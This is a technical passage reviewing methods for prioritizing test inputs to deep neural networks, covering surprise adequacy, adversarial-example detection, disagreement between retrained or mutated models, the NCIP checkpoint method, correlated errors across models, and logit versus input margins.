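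In the original study, Kim and colleagues also claimed that sampling across a wide range of surprise helps with retraining. They retrained the digit network on 100 altered images and tested it on altered images of the same type. Accuracy was 15.60% when they drew the 100 images from the lowest quarter of the DSA range and 27.69% when they drew them from the full range. This gain of 12 percentage points is the 77.5% improvement in the paper's abstract. In the extended study, the same comparison gave 24.57% and 28.86%. The full range gave the best result in 39 of the 66 comparisons in that study, but the differences tended to be small, and Kim and colleagues now caution against using surprise alone to guide retraining.

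### Evidence on errors

The experiment in both studies that is most relevant to test prioritization compares surprise with correctness. Kim and colleagues sorted each dataset's test images by surprise and measured the network's accuracy on the least surprising images, then on larger and larger sets that included more surprising ones. They repeated this starting with the most surprising images, and averaged 20 random orders for comparison. Sets that started with the most surprising images had lower accuracy. The original study found this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the extended study found it on five datasets, including ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images.

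These results are good evidence that networks make more errors on more surprising inputs, across networks whose accuracy ranges from 50.54% to 99.36%, but weaker evidence about how useful the ranking is. Kim and colleagues present the results as curves and do not give APFD or AUROC values for finding errors. In the extended study, the digit network makes only 64 errors on its 10,000 test images, compared with about 1,812 for the CIFAR-10 network, so a few errors can noticeably change the start of the digit network's curve.

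### Evidence from adversarial examples

Both studies give exact figures for a different task, detecting adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network misbehave. In the original study, Kim and colleagues used five attack methods to alter the 10,000 test images in each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained a simple classifier to separate altered from unaltered images by their surprise scores, using 1,000 images of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 9,000 of each kind.

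AUROC here is the probability that a random altered image ranks above a random unaltered one. With DSA computed from all neurons, AUROC ranged from 0.970 to 0.994 across the five attacks on the digit network, and from 0.717 to 0.928 on the CIFAR-10 network. The choice of layer also matters, and the table gives some results for individual layers under three attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a variant of the basic iterative method (BIM-B), and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W).

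| Network | Score and layer | FGSM | BIM-B | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LSA, first activation layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | LSA, last hidden layer | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| MNIST | DSA, last hidden layer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSA, first pooling layer | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSA, third pooling layer | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | DSA, last hidden layer | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

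In the digit network's last hidden layer, LSA usually gave images altered by the C&W attack lower surprise scores than ordinary test images, so its AUROC was 0.38, worse than chance. DSA detected the same altered images almost perfectly from the same layer. Unfamiliar inputs therefore do not always leave rare activation traces, and whether a tester notices them can depend on the formula.

Adversarial detection is also an indirect test of the case for surprise. Attacks alter images specifically to mislead the network, which may produce unusual activations that ordinary errors do not. The unaltered images used for comparison also include ordinary errors, especially on CIFAR-10, where the network misclassifies almost a fifth of them. A score could therefore separate altered from unaltered images perfectly and still do no better than chance at identifying which unaltered images the network misclassifies.

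Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, repeated part of this experiment with a different digit network, which they trained 100 times. They also tested more realistic changes, such as different contrast or added marks. DSA's average AUROC was 0.97 for adversarial images and 0.84 for the realistic corruptions, and LSA's was 0.92 and 0.78. They ignored whether the network classified each image correctly, so a corrupted 7 counted as an image to detect even if the network still classified it as a 7. Their results support the claim that surprise detects unfamiliar inputs, but they did not test whether it finds errors.

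Researchers mostly use artificial changes when they test scores on changed inputs. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 26 papers on choosing tests and found that 23 focused mainly on original test data. Adversarial inputs appeared in 11 of the papers and corrupted inputs in 8, but only 2 used natural distribution shifts. The shortage of natural shifts is a particular gap in the case for surprise, because the main reason to prefer surprise to softmax uncertainty is that networks meet unfamiliar inputs in real use.

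### Choosing a layer

The original study suggested that DSA benefits from a deeper layer. After testing more networks, Kim and colleagues found that the deepest layer detected adversarial examples best in only 17 of 57 combinations of network, score and attack, and they no longer recommend it as a general rule. In the table above, the first pooling layer works better for LSA against FGSM on CIFAR-10, but the third works better against BIM-B. To find the best layer, a tester would need examples of the inputs to be detected, and may not have any before testing.

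Small technical settings can affect the results as much as the choice of layer. LSA usually leaves out neurons whose activations hardly vary, because kernel density estimation can fail when they are included. In the extended study's digit network, the last hidden layer has 128 neurons. With all of them included, LSA's AUROC for C&W images was 0.69. The default setting removed 8 neurons and gave 0.34, and a stricter setting removed 17 and gave 0.64. On the other four attacks, AUROC varied by less than 0.01 across the three settings.

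### Computation and retraining

Surprise scores need much more computation than softmax scores. DSA compares each new trace with the training traces, so scoring 10,000 test digits against 60,000 training digits requires computing about 600 million distances. The original code took 4 minutes 44 seconds on Weiss and colleagues' laptop. They rewrote it to process many inputs at once and run on several processor cores, which cut the time to 13 seconds without changing the method. The number of distances still grows with the size of the training set.

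Using only part of the training data also saves time. Weiss and colleagues found that DSA lost less than 1% of its AUROC for adversarial digits when they used a random third of the training set. Kim and colleagues used a random tenth, which cut the time for DSA on the house-number network from 1,805 seconds to 135. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from the full training set.

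A sample can also be too small. Kim and colleagues write that every correlation in this experiment exceeded 0.80, but their results include 0.64 for MDSA with a tenth of CIFAR-100, and LSA gave no result in that case. The likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has 500 training images for each of its 100 classes, so a tenth leaves about 50 per class. The chosen layer has 64 neurons, and a covariance matrix for that many neurons has no inverse if it comes from only 50 traces. Testers who sample therefore need to check how many traces remain in each class, not just in total.

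MDSA takes the least computation once the tester has the mean and the covariance matrix, so Kim and colleagues recommend it as the default. Computing the mean and covariance still requires running the network on the training data. For ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images, computing MDSA took more than four hours with the full training set and about 27 minutes with a tenth of it. The rankings from the two runs had a correlation of 0.75.

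In their review, Weiss and colleagues also pointed out a problem that earlier work had overlooked. Training involves random choices, such as the network's starting weights, so training the same design twice gives different networks with different activation traces. Across their 100 networks trained to recognize digits, LSA's AUROC for adversarial images ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, while DSA's varied by 0.02. They advise averaging LSA over several independently trained networks, which multiplies the computation for a score that already required a lot of it. This result comes from one simple dataset, but it shows that an LSA result from a single network may not carry over to the next version of that network.

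Weiss and colleagues also reviewed how other researchers had used surprise scores. They found 105 citations of the original study in about two years, but only 15 of the citing papers used the scores in an experiment. Several of these used the scores as a baseline for a new method, which outperformed them.

### Labelling cost in autonomous driving

The largest practical saving reported for surprise comes from object segmentation for autonomous cars, where labels are especially expensive. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020), which Kim, Feldt and Yoo wrote with Jeongil Ju, is an industrial case study of this task. The network has to outline and classify each object in a road scene. To label one image, a person has to do the same by hand, which takes far longer than choosing a single class for the whole image.

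A segmentation network can be partly right about an image, so the usual measure of its accuracy is intersection over union. This is the area that the predicted and correct regions share, divided by the area they cover together. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, the result is 80/120, or 0.67.

The case study that introduced MDSA found that surprise correlates with the network's accuracy. Engineers can therefore use surprise to estimate how well the network handles an unlabelled image, and pay for fewer labels. The study reports savings of up to 50% of the labelling cost with negligible inaccuracy in the evaluation. The savings depend on how much inaccuracy engineers can tolerate at each stage of development.

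Estimating average accuracy is easier than finding individual errors, because estimates that are too high for some images can be offset by estimates that are too low for others. But a tester who skips an image because its surprise is low will not find out if the network missed a pedestrian in it.

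## The case for disagreement between models

Retraining a network from new random weights moves its decision boundary, even if the design and the data stay the same. An input that lies between the old boundary and the new one gets a different class from each network. A tester can therefore look for inputs near the boundary by training several networks and labelling the inputs on which they disagree.

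Suppose five training runs of the toy network put its boundary at 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. At $x = 0.9$, two networks output "high" and three output "low". At 1.5, four output "high" and one outputs "low". At 3, all five output "high". Vote disagreement, the share of networks that don't output the most common class, is 0.4, 0.2 and 0 at these inputs. It falls as the input moves away from the middle of the range of boundary positions.

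Disagreement also points to errors for a reason unrelated to distance. When two networks give an input different classes, at least one of them is wrong. If both come from the same training procedure, they are equally likely to be wrong, so on average the network under test misclassifies at least half of the inputs on which they disagree. By comparison, a network with 95% accuracy misclassifies 5% of randomly chosen inputs. Softmax and surprise scores have no similar guarantee.

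### How much retraining changes

Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, measure the chance that two training runs assign different classes to a random input. They trained 40 copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tracked this chance and the test error during training. The two curves had very similar shapes. Some similarity is expected, since two networks that each misclassify 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%. The result also compares whole networks at different stages of training, so it doesn't establish that disagreement picks out the right inputs within one test set.

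*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compares repeated training runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Predictions changed more often on misclassified images, but they changed on correctly classified ones too.

Retraining a network moves its decision boundary more between images than at the images themselves. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, blended CIFAR-10 images three at a time in varying proportions and checked whether networks from two training runs classified each blend the same way. Two ResNet-18 networks agreed on 83.74% of the blends. Their average test accuracy was 95.30%, so they could disagree on at most about 9.4% of the test images, compared with about 16% of the blends. Changing the training algorithm raised agreement on the blends to 87.22% but barely changed accuracy. The amount of disagreement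 therefore depends partly on the training method.

### Ensembles, dropout and mutants

The direct way to get several networks is to train the same design separately from different random starting weights, which produces a deep ensemble. Training ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training one.

Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training. Dropout switches off random neurons, normally only during training. If it stays on afterwards, each run of the network gives a slightly different prediction for the same input. Byun and colleagues ran the network on each input 10 or 100 times, averaged the softmax outputs and used the entropy of the average as the score. They cite a proof that a network with dropout before every layer of weights approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

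A tester can also make many slightly damaged copies of a trained network. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) made such copies, called mutants, by adding noise to weights, shuffling them, swapping neurons or inverting neurons' activations. They kept only mutants with at least 90% of the original network's accuracy. An input's label change rate is the share of mutants that classify it differently from the original network. With 500 mutants and the smallest changes they tried, the average rate on MNIST was 1.28% for correctly classified digits and 14.58% for misclassified ones. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 2.20% and 17.95%.

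These gaps are large, but the explanation is less certain. Wang and colleagues, who were mainly trying to detect adversarial images, hypothesize that these images lie near the decision boundary because attackers look for the smallest change that works. A small movement of the boundary would then reclassify them. On MNIST, though, images from the C&W attack, which minimizes the change, had a label change rate of 12.07%, compared with 47.56% for images from FGSM, which does not. On CIFAR-10, the C&W images had the higher rate, 19.77% compared with 14.06%. Closeness to the boundary may explain part of the effect, but it doesn't explain the MNIST result.

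PRIMA, a test prioritization method, mutates both the network and the input, then trains a ranking model on how the predictions change. Liu and colleagues classify this as learning to rank from labelled examples. A tester needs some labelled failures before using PRIMA.

### Mutual information

Vote disagreement ignores how strongly each network favours its class. Mutual information uses the full softmax outputs. If $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ are the outputs of $M$ networks for one input, $\bar{p}$ is their average and $H$ is entropy, then

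$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

Suppose two networks give one input, the split input, outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, using natural logarithms. Each network's own output has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. For another input, the tied input, both networks give (0.5, 0.5). The average again has an entropy of 0.69, but each output also has that entropy, so the mutual information is zero.

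The tied input lies on both networks' decision boundaries. The split input lies on neither, and each network has a probability margin of 0.8 for it. Mutual information still ranks the split input above the tied one. The entropy of the average, which Byun and colleagues use, is the same for both inputs.

If a system averages its networks' outputs to make a prediction, the split input is on that system's decision boundary, because the average is a tie. But when a tester trains extra networks only to score inputs for one network, the split input is well inside one of that network's regions.

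Disagreement between models measures how unsettled the boundary is around an input. Suppose an input is a distance $d$ from the boundary's average position, and retraining shifts the nearest stretch of boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $s$. The chance that a new training run puts the input on the other side is then $\Phi(-d/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. This chance is 2.3% for an input with $d = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$, and 31% for one with $d = 1$ and $s = 2$. The second input is five times as far from the boundary but changes class more than 13 times as often. Ranking by disagreement matches ranking by distance only if $s is roughly the same everywhere.

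Byun and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by a lack of training data from uncertainty caused by noise in the input, although their score combines the two. Mutual information is meant to measure the first kind, which can be an advantage for a tester. It is high where the training data allow several answers, even if every network is confident in its own. But it is low for a truly ambiguous image, such as a digit halfway between a 5 and a 6, if all the networks agree that it is ambiguous. A network that correctly gives each digit a probability of one half will still get half of such images wrong, so a tester looking for errors would want them ranked near the top.

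### NCIP uses checkpoints from one training run

Liu and colleagues' method, NCIP (Neural-Collapse-Inspired Prioritization), combines a softmax score with disagreement between checkpoints from a single training run. Checkpoints are copies of the network saved during training, usually one after each epoch (a pass through the training data).

The method takes its name from a pattern that appears late in training, usually after the network makes almost no errors on the training data. In the last hidden layer, the activations for each class cluster tightly around their mean. The class means spread out at equal angles, the output layer's weights line up with them, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean. Liu and colleagues reason that checkpoints that share this geometry should agree on easy inputs, so an input whose prediction still changes between them is probably risky.

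The method chooses 30 checkpoints that differ in how evenly their class directions are spread. Each candidate checkpoint's score is the standard deviation of the cosine similarities between the output layer's weight vectors, over all pairs of classes. The set starts with the final checkpoint, and each step adds the checkpoint whose score is furthest from the nearest score already in the set.

The selected checkpoints can come from early in training. The candidates are the last 90% of checkpoints, so a run of 100 epochs supplies epochs 11 to 100, and the selection rule favours variety. When Liu and colleagues narrowed the candidates to the last 10%, results generally got worse. On one network for TinyImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes, the number of distinct kinds of error found fell from 445 to 410. Comparing the finished network with much less finished versions of itself therefore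 seems to help, which is hard to reconcile with the reasoning about geometry late in training. Liu and colleagues also found that rankings improved with longer training, from 0.81 after 10 epochs to 0.94 after 100 for one CIFAR-10 network, and they attribute this to stronger neural collapse. Longer training also gives a more accurate network and more checkpoints, so that experiment can't isolate the cause.

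NCIP measures instability by total variation distance (TVD). If $S$ is the set of chosen checkpoints and $T$ is the final one,

$$\text{TVD}(x) = \frac{1}{2|S|}\sum_{m \in S}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big|p_c^{(m)}(x) - p_c^{(T)}(x)\big|$$

If the final output is (0.9, 0.1), a checkpoint with an output of (0.6, 0.4) contributes a distance of 0.3 to this average. An input that every checkpoint rates at (0.5, 0.5) has a TVD of zero, the same problem as with mutual information. Liu and colleagues deal with it by adding the final network's probability margin:

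$$\text{NCIP}(x) = z\big(\text{TVD}(x)\big) + z\big(1 - \text{margin}(x)\big)$$

Here $z$ subtracts the mean over the test set and divides by the standard deviation, which puts the two signals on the same scale.

### Which signal produces the gains

Liu and colleagues tested NCIP on 14 networks, two for each of seven datasets. Five datasets contain images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) and two contain text (IMDB film reviews and AG News articles). They used the same measure as Byun and colleagues, on which a random order scores above 0.5. NCIP had the best score on 13 of the 14 networks for the whole ranking and on 9 for the first 500 inputs. According to the abstract, it improved on the baselines by 1.5% to 16.6% for the whole ranking and by 4.9% to 20.6% for the first 500 inputs.

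The ablation, an experiment that removes parts of the method, gives a better idea of where the gains come from.

| Network | DeepGini | TVD only | TVD and margin | TVD and checkpoint selection | Full NCIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.909 | 0.904 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.894 | 0.904 |
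| IMDB, Transformer | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.851 | 0.844 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.883 | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.903 | 0.909 |

TVD without checkpoint selection is about as good on average as DeepGini, which needs only the final network. Selection adds 0.018 to TVD's score, and the margin then adds another 0.006. The ablation does not include the margin alone, but IMDB has only two classes, so the margin must rank its inputs exactly as DeepGini does and would score 0.725. On IMDB, the disagreement signal accounts for nearly all of the combined method's performance, and adding the margin to the selected checkpoints makes the ranking slightly worse.

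IMDB is also the exception. NCIP beats DeepGini by an average of 0.013 across the ten image networks, and its two largest gains, 0.119 and 0.070, are both on text Transformers. The margin contributes more to variety. In the top 5% of the CIFAR-100 DenseNet ranking, TVD with selection finds 350 distinct pairs of correct and predicted classes, DeepGini finds 360, and the full method finds 374.

On adversarial images, NCIP scored 0.937 for the whole ranking, second to TDPR at 0.946. TDPR, from *Prioritizing Test Inputs for DNNs Using Training Dynamics*, also follows predictions through training but feeds them to a learned ranking model. Liu and colleagues describe NCIP as second for the first 500 adversarial images too, but it is sixth in their results, behind DeepGini and DSA among others, although all six scores are within 0.004 of each other.

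Their baselines include Monte Carlo dropout, which does much worse than DeepGini on most of the networks, but no ensemble of separately trained networks. So it remains open whether 30 checkpoints are a good substitute for retraining. Unlike separate runs, checkpoints share their starting weights and the order of their training examples.

### Computation and access

Ranking a test set by disagreement requires running every member model on it, rather than running a single network once. Liu and colleagues timed several methods on ResNet-152, a large network, using TinyImageNet. Computing the softmax scores took about 19 seconds. NCIP took 148 seconds to choose its checkpoints, which a tester does once, and 374 seconds to score the inputs. Monte Carlo dropout took 749 seconds, and training TDPR's ranking model took more than two hours. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of mutants they had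 to run by using a statistical test that stops as soon as the evidence is clear enough. With one type of mutant, the test used an average of 74 mutants per image on MNIST and 86 on CIFAR-10.

These times are short compared with the time it takes to label thousands of images. Access to checkpoints is the bigger obstacle. A tester can use NCIP only if somebody kept most of the checkpoints for it to select from. The CIFAR-100 networks trained for 500 epochs, which gives 450 candidates. If each takes 100 megabytes, the set takes 45 gigabytes. Liu and colleagues accept that the method does not suit a supplier's network that arrives without its checkpoints. It can work with the checkpoints from fine-tuning alone. When they tested it this way on two small language models, NCIP came first on one and just behind the best method on the other.

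### Errors that every network shares

In the toy example, the five networks' boundaries lie between 0.4 and 1.6, and the true boundary is at 0. All five wrongly classify $x = 0.01$ as "low". The network whose boundary is at 1 misclassifies everything between 0 and 1, but the others agree with it on everything between 0 and 0.4. If inputs are evenly spread, disagreement therefore fails to flag 40% of that network's errors. Training more networks helps only if some of their boundaries fall below 0.4.

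*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines average wrong agreement as the share of comparisons between two ensemble members, over all inputs, in which both choose the same wrong class. A tester who compares only those two networks cannot detect such an error.

*Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) found that separately trained image classifiers learn the examples in real datasets in a similar order, even when their training sets are different samples from the same source. If one network has not learned an example by the end of training, the others are therefore likely not to have learned it either.

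The recent measurements of shared errors come from language models and from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is the closest to a deep ensemble, because it compares two language models that differ only in the random seed for the last stage of training. Both models judge the quality of other models' answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If each judge were wrong on 20% of items, a correlation of 0.37 would mean that the second judge erred on about 50% of the items the first got wrong, instead of the 20% expected if their errors were independent. But both judges started from the same base model, so they had more in common than the members of a deep ensemble, which start from different random weights.

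Different models share errors as well. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), the errors of 17 vision-language models had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, so together the models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another, roughly twice the baseline rates or more. More accurate models had more similar errors. If image classifiers follow the same pattern, disagreement will reveal a smaller share of errors as networks improve.

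Shared errors harm voting more than they harm error finding. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice legal questions, and those that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. Assuming the best model was among the 15, another model gave the correct answer on at least 83% of the questions it got wrong. Such disagreement helps a tester find errors only if it is less common on questions the best model answers correctly, and it may not be, because many of the 14 other models are weaker.

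Those models also differed in design, unlike the members of a deep ensemble. Somepalli and colleagues found that convolutional networks such as ResNet have similar decision regions, while vision transformers have noticeably different ones. Adding a transformer could therefore expose errors that every ResNet shares. But the guarantee that at least half of all disagreements are errors holds only for networks of equal accuracy. Their transformer was 75.49% accurate on CIFAR-10 and their ResNet-18 was 95.30%, so the ResNet could be wrong on at most 19% of the images they disagreed on.

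## Do the scores track distance to the boundary?

The earlier claim that softmax uncertainty ranks inputs by distance in a linear two-class classifier follows from a short derivation. The gap between the two logits is $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, which is zero on the boundary. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the gap by $w \cdot \delta$. For a change of a given size, this effect is largest when $\delta$ lies along $w$, where it equals $\lVert w \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$. The smallest change that closes the gap therefore has size

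$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The softmax output for the predicted class is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-|g|})$. Solving for the gap and substituting gives

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{\lVert w \rVert} \ln \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The distance therefore always rises with the softmax output. This holds under other norms too. If distance is measured by the largest change to any single input coordinate, the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute weights, which is also the same for every input.

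A fixed score threshold can still correspond to different distances in two networks that make identical predictions. As the first section showed, multiplying the toy network's logits by ten changes its softmax outputs but not its boundary. If a tester labels every input whose largest softmax output is below 0.9, that covers everything within 2.2 units of the boundary in the original network, but only within 0.22 units in the rescaled one.

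*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) calls this sensitivity to scale a critical issue for classifiers that decline to answer when unsure, and proposes two scores that use the logits directly. Rescaling the logits multiplies every logit margin by the same number, so it doesn't change how inputs rank by margin, though with more than two classes it can change how they rank by softmax score.

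### The slope of the logit margin

In a deep network, the gap between the top two logits doesn't change at a constant rate as the input moves. Close to an input $x$, though, it is roughly linear, and its gradient $\nabla g(x)$ takes the place of $w$:

$$d(x) \approx \frac{g(x)}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert}$$

Mouton uses this first-order Taylor approximation to estimate margins. Unlike $\lVert w \rVert$, the divisor varies between inputs. This is why the input with the larger logit margin was closer to the boundary in the first section's example of uneven slopes. In a two-class network, every softmax score would select the other input for labelling first, even though it is farther from the boundary.

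The choice of norm can now also affect the ranking. Suppose two inputs each have a gap of 1, and their gradients are (3, 4) and (5, 0). Both gradients have Euclidean length 5, so both inputs are about 0.2 from the boundary in Euclidean distance. Under the norm that counts only the largest single change, the second input is still about 0.2 away, but the first is only about 1/7 (0.14) away because small changes to both of its numbers add up.

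The estimate is also only as accurate as the straight-line approximation. For example, if the gap is $x^2 - 1$, the input $x = 3$ is 2 away from the nearest boundary point, $x = 1$. The gap at $x = 3$ is 8 and the slope is 6, so the estimate is $8/6 \approx 1.33$. Moving the input 1.33 toward the boundary and estimating again adds 0.53, and a third step adds 0.13, for a total of 1.99.

### Measuring the input margin

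DeepFool, an adversarial attack that researchers often use to measure distance, treats the boundaries with other classes as flat, steps towards the nearest, and repeats until the prediction changes. The Carlini and Wagner attack instead searches for the smallest change to the input that produces a different class. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) points out that the distance either attack finds is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. There may be a closer point where the prediction also changes.

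Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, measured an input's distance to the boundary by the size of the smallest adversarial change that the Carlini and Wagner attack could find. They say this is generally more accurate than counting the steps a simpler attack needs, but 10 to 100 times slower on average.

Attacks that search within a fixed distance are less suitable for ranking images by their distance to the boundary. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) notes that a search limited to a distance of 0.5 cannot succeed for any image more than 0.5 from the boundary. With a larger limit, the search may return a boundary point much further away than the nearest one. Distances vary widely between images in the same dataset, so no single limit suits them all.

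A lower limit on the distance to the boundary requires a proof that no smaller change can alter the prediction. If the gap $g(x)$ between the top two classes can never change faster than $L$ per unit of distance, the boundary must be at least $g(x)/L$ away. With a gap of 2 and an $L$ of 50, the lower limit is 0.04. If an attack crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.12, the true distance is between 0.04 and 0.12. A second input with limits of 0.08 and 0.30 might be closer to the boundary than the first or further from it, so even valid limits may not determine how the inputs rank.

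Verification software can find tighter lower limits on the distance to the boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) reports that exact methods are practical only up to about 100,000 activations. Approximate methods are faster, but they can fail to certify a safe input and are still hard to apply to large image networks and transformers.

| Method | What it gives | Computation |
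|---|---|---|
| Gap divided by slope | An estimate, which may be too high or too low | One run, and one gradient for each rival class |
| DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner | An upper limit | Many runs and gradients |
| Approximate verification | A lower limit | Heavy for large networks |
| Exact verification | The true distance, by testing one radius after another | Feasible only for smaller networks |

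A network may not have the margins its training aimed for, so a tester still has to measure them. Adversarial training trains a network on altered images so that small changes no longer alter its predictions. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) used DeepFool to measure several versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One version was trained to withstand a change of a chosen size to every pixel, but its average distance to the boundary was smaller than that size. DeepFool gives upper limits on distance, so the true average is no larger.

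The nearest boundary point may also be an image that no camera would take. Mouton therefore proposes a constrained margin, which limits the search to principal components, directions in which the data vary. Constrained margins were generally better than other margin measures at predicting how well a network performs on new data. This result compares networks, so it doesn't show that constrained margins are better at ranking a single network's inputs. But it suggests that the shortest distance across all directions may not be the right one for testers to use.

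### Distance in feature space

Measuring distance in the last hidden layer avoids most of this work. The output layer is linear, so the distance from an input's activations to the boundary between its predicted class $i$ and a rival class $j$ has an exact formula:

$$d_{ij}(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert}$$

Here $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the output layer's weights for the two classes, and the smallest of these distances is the distance to the decision boundary. The closest boundary may not be the one with the class that has the second-highest logit. Suppose the logit gaps to classes B and C are 2 and 3, and the weight differences have lengths of 4 and 10. The boundary with B is then 0.5 away and the boundary with C is 0.3 away, but the logit margin is the gap to B. The margin is exactly proportional to feature-space distance only if every pair of classes has weights equally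 far apart.

CertPri, a test prioritization method, is a direct alternative to a proxy. Its full title, as listed in *FAST* (2024), describes "certifiable prioritization for deep neural networks via movement cost in feature space". A movement cost measures how far an input's activations have to move, rather than inferring closeness from softmax outputs. When the movement is to the decision boundary, the formula above gives the cost. CertPri's official software works with fewer models than a softmax score does, since Li and colleagues could not apply it to BERT, a common text model.

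*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) measures each input's distance in feature space to the decision boundaries and to the convex hull of each class's training data, which is the smallest convex region containing all of that class's activations. For a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, finding the nearest boundary point took about 50 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and finding the nearest hull point took about 100.

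Yousefzadeh calculates the distance to a particular rival class by optimization, because some classes may not border each other. The aeroplane and alligator classes, for instance, might have other classes between them. The nearest tie between those two classes, as given by the formula for $d_{ij}$, can then lie in a region where a third class has a higher logit.

An input's distance to its class's training data and its distance to the decision boundary have to be measured separately, because an input far from the training data can be either close to a boundary or far from one. Assigning each CIFAR-10 test image to the class with the nearest training-data hull was 94.40% accurate, compared with 94.37% for the network's own predictions. A score based on feature space can therefore classify well without measuring distance to the decision boundary.

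Feature-space distances are exact, but they don't directly give the size of the image change needed to cross the boundary. Two inputs can each be 0.3 from the boundary in the last hidden layer, while one needs a much larger pixel change to cross it because the earlier layers respond less strongly to changes in that input. There may also be no image that produces the activations at the nearest boundary point.

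### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the logit margin ranks inputs in the same order as the input margin. They call a network margin-consistent if, for any two inputs,

$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2)$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the input margin and $d_{\text{out}}$ the logit margin. They wanted to find vulnerable inputs, whose prediction an attacker could change with a small alteration. They prove that a network is margin-consistent exactly when, for every size of alteration, some cutoff on the logit margin separates the vulnerable inputs from the rest.

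If the logit margin ranks even one pair of inputs in the wrong order, a cutoff on it can fail to separate inputs near the boundary from those farther away. Suppose input A has an input margin of 0.02 and a logit margin of 3, while input B has an input margin of 0.05 and a logit margin of 1. An alteration of size 0.03 can change the prediction for A but not for B. If we flag inputs with logit margins below a cutoff, any cutoff high enough to flag A also flags B.

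Real networks are only approximately consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the two margins agree. It is the share of input pairs that both margins rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 means the margins agree on 87.5% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half.

They took 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, and estimated the input margin of all 10,000 test images with FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, with no limit on search distance. To check the estimates, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had a margin above 8/255 (8 steps on a pixel's 255-step scale) with the share that withstood a standard set of attacks of that size. The two shares differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10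 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

| Networks | Kendall's τ | AUROC for vulnerable images | Robust images flagged when catching 95% of vulnerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.930 to 0.979 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.944 to 0.980 | 12% to 30% |
| DI0, on CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |
| XU80, on CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |

For 30 of the 32 networks, the logit margin is a good proxy for the input margin. Results were similar on ImageNet and on networks trained to resist Euclidean changes. Even at a τ of 0.85, though, the two margins put one pair of inputs in 13 in opposite orders.

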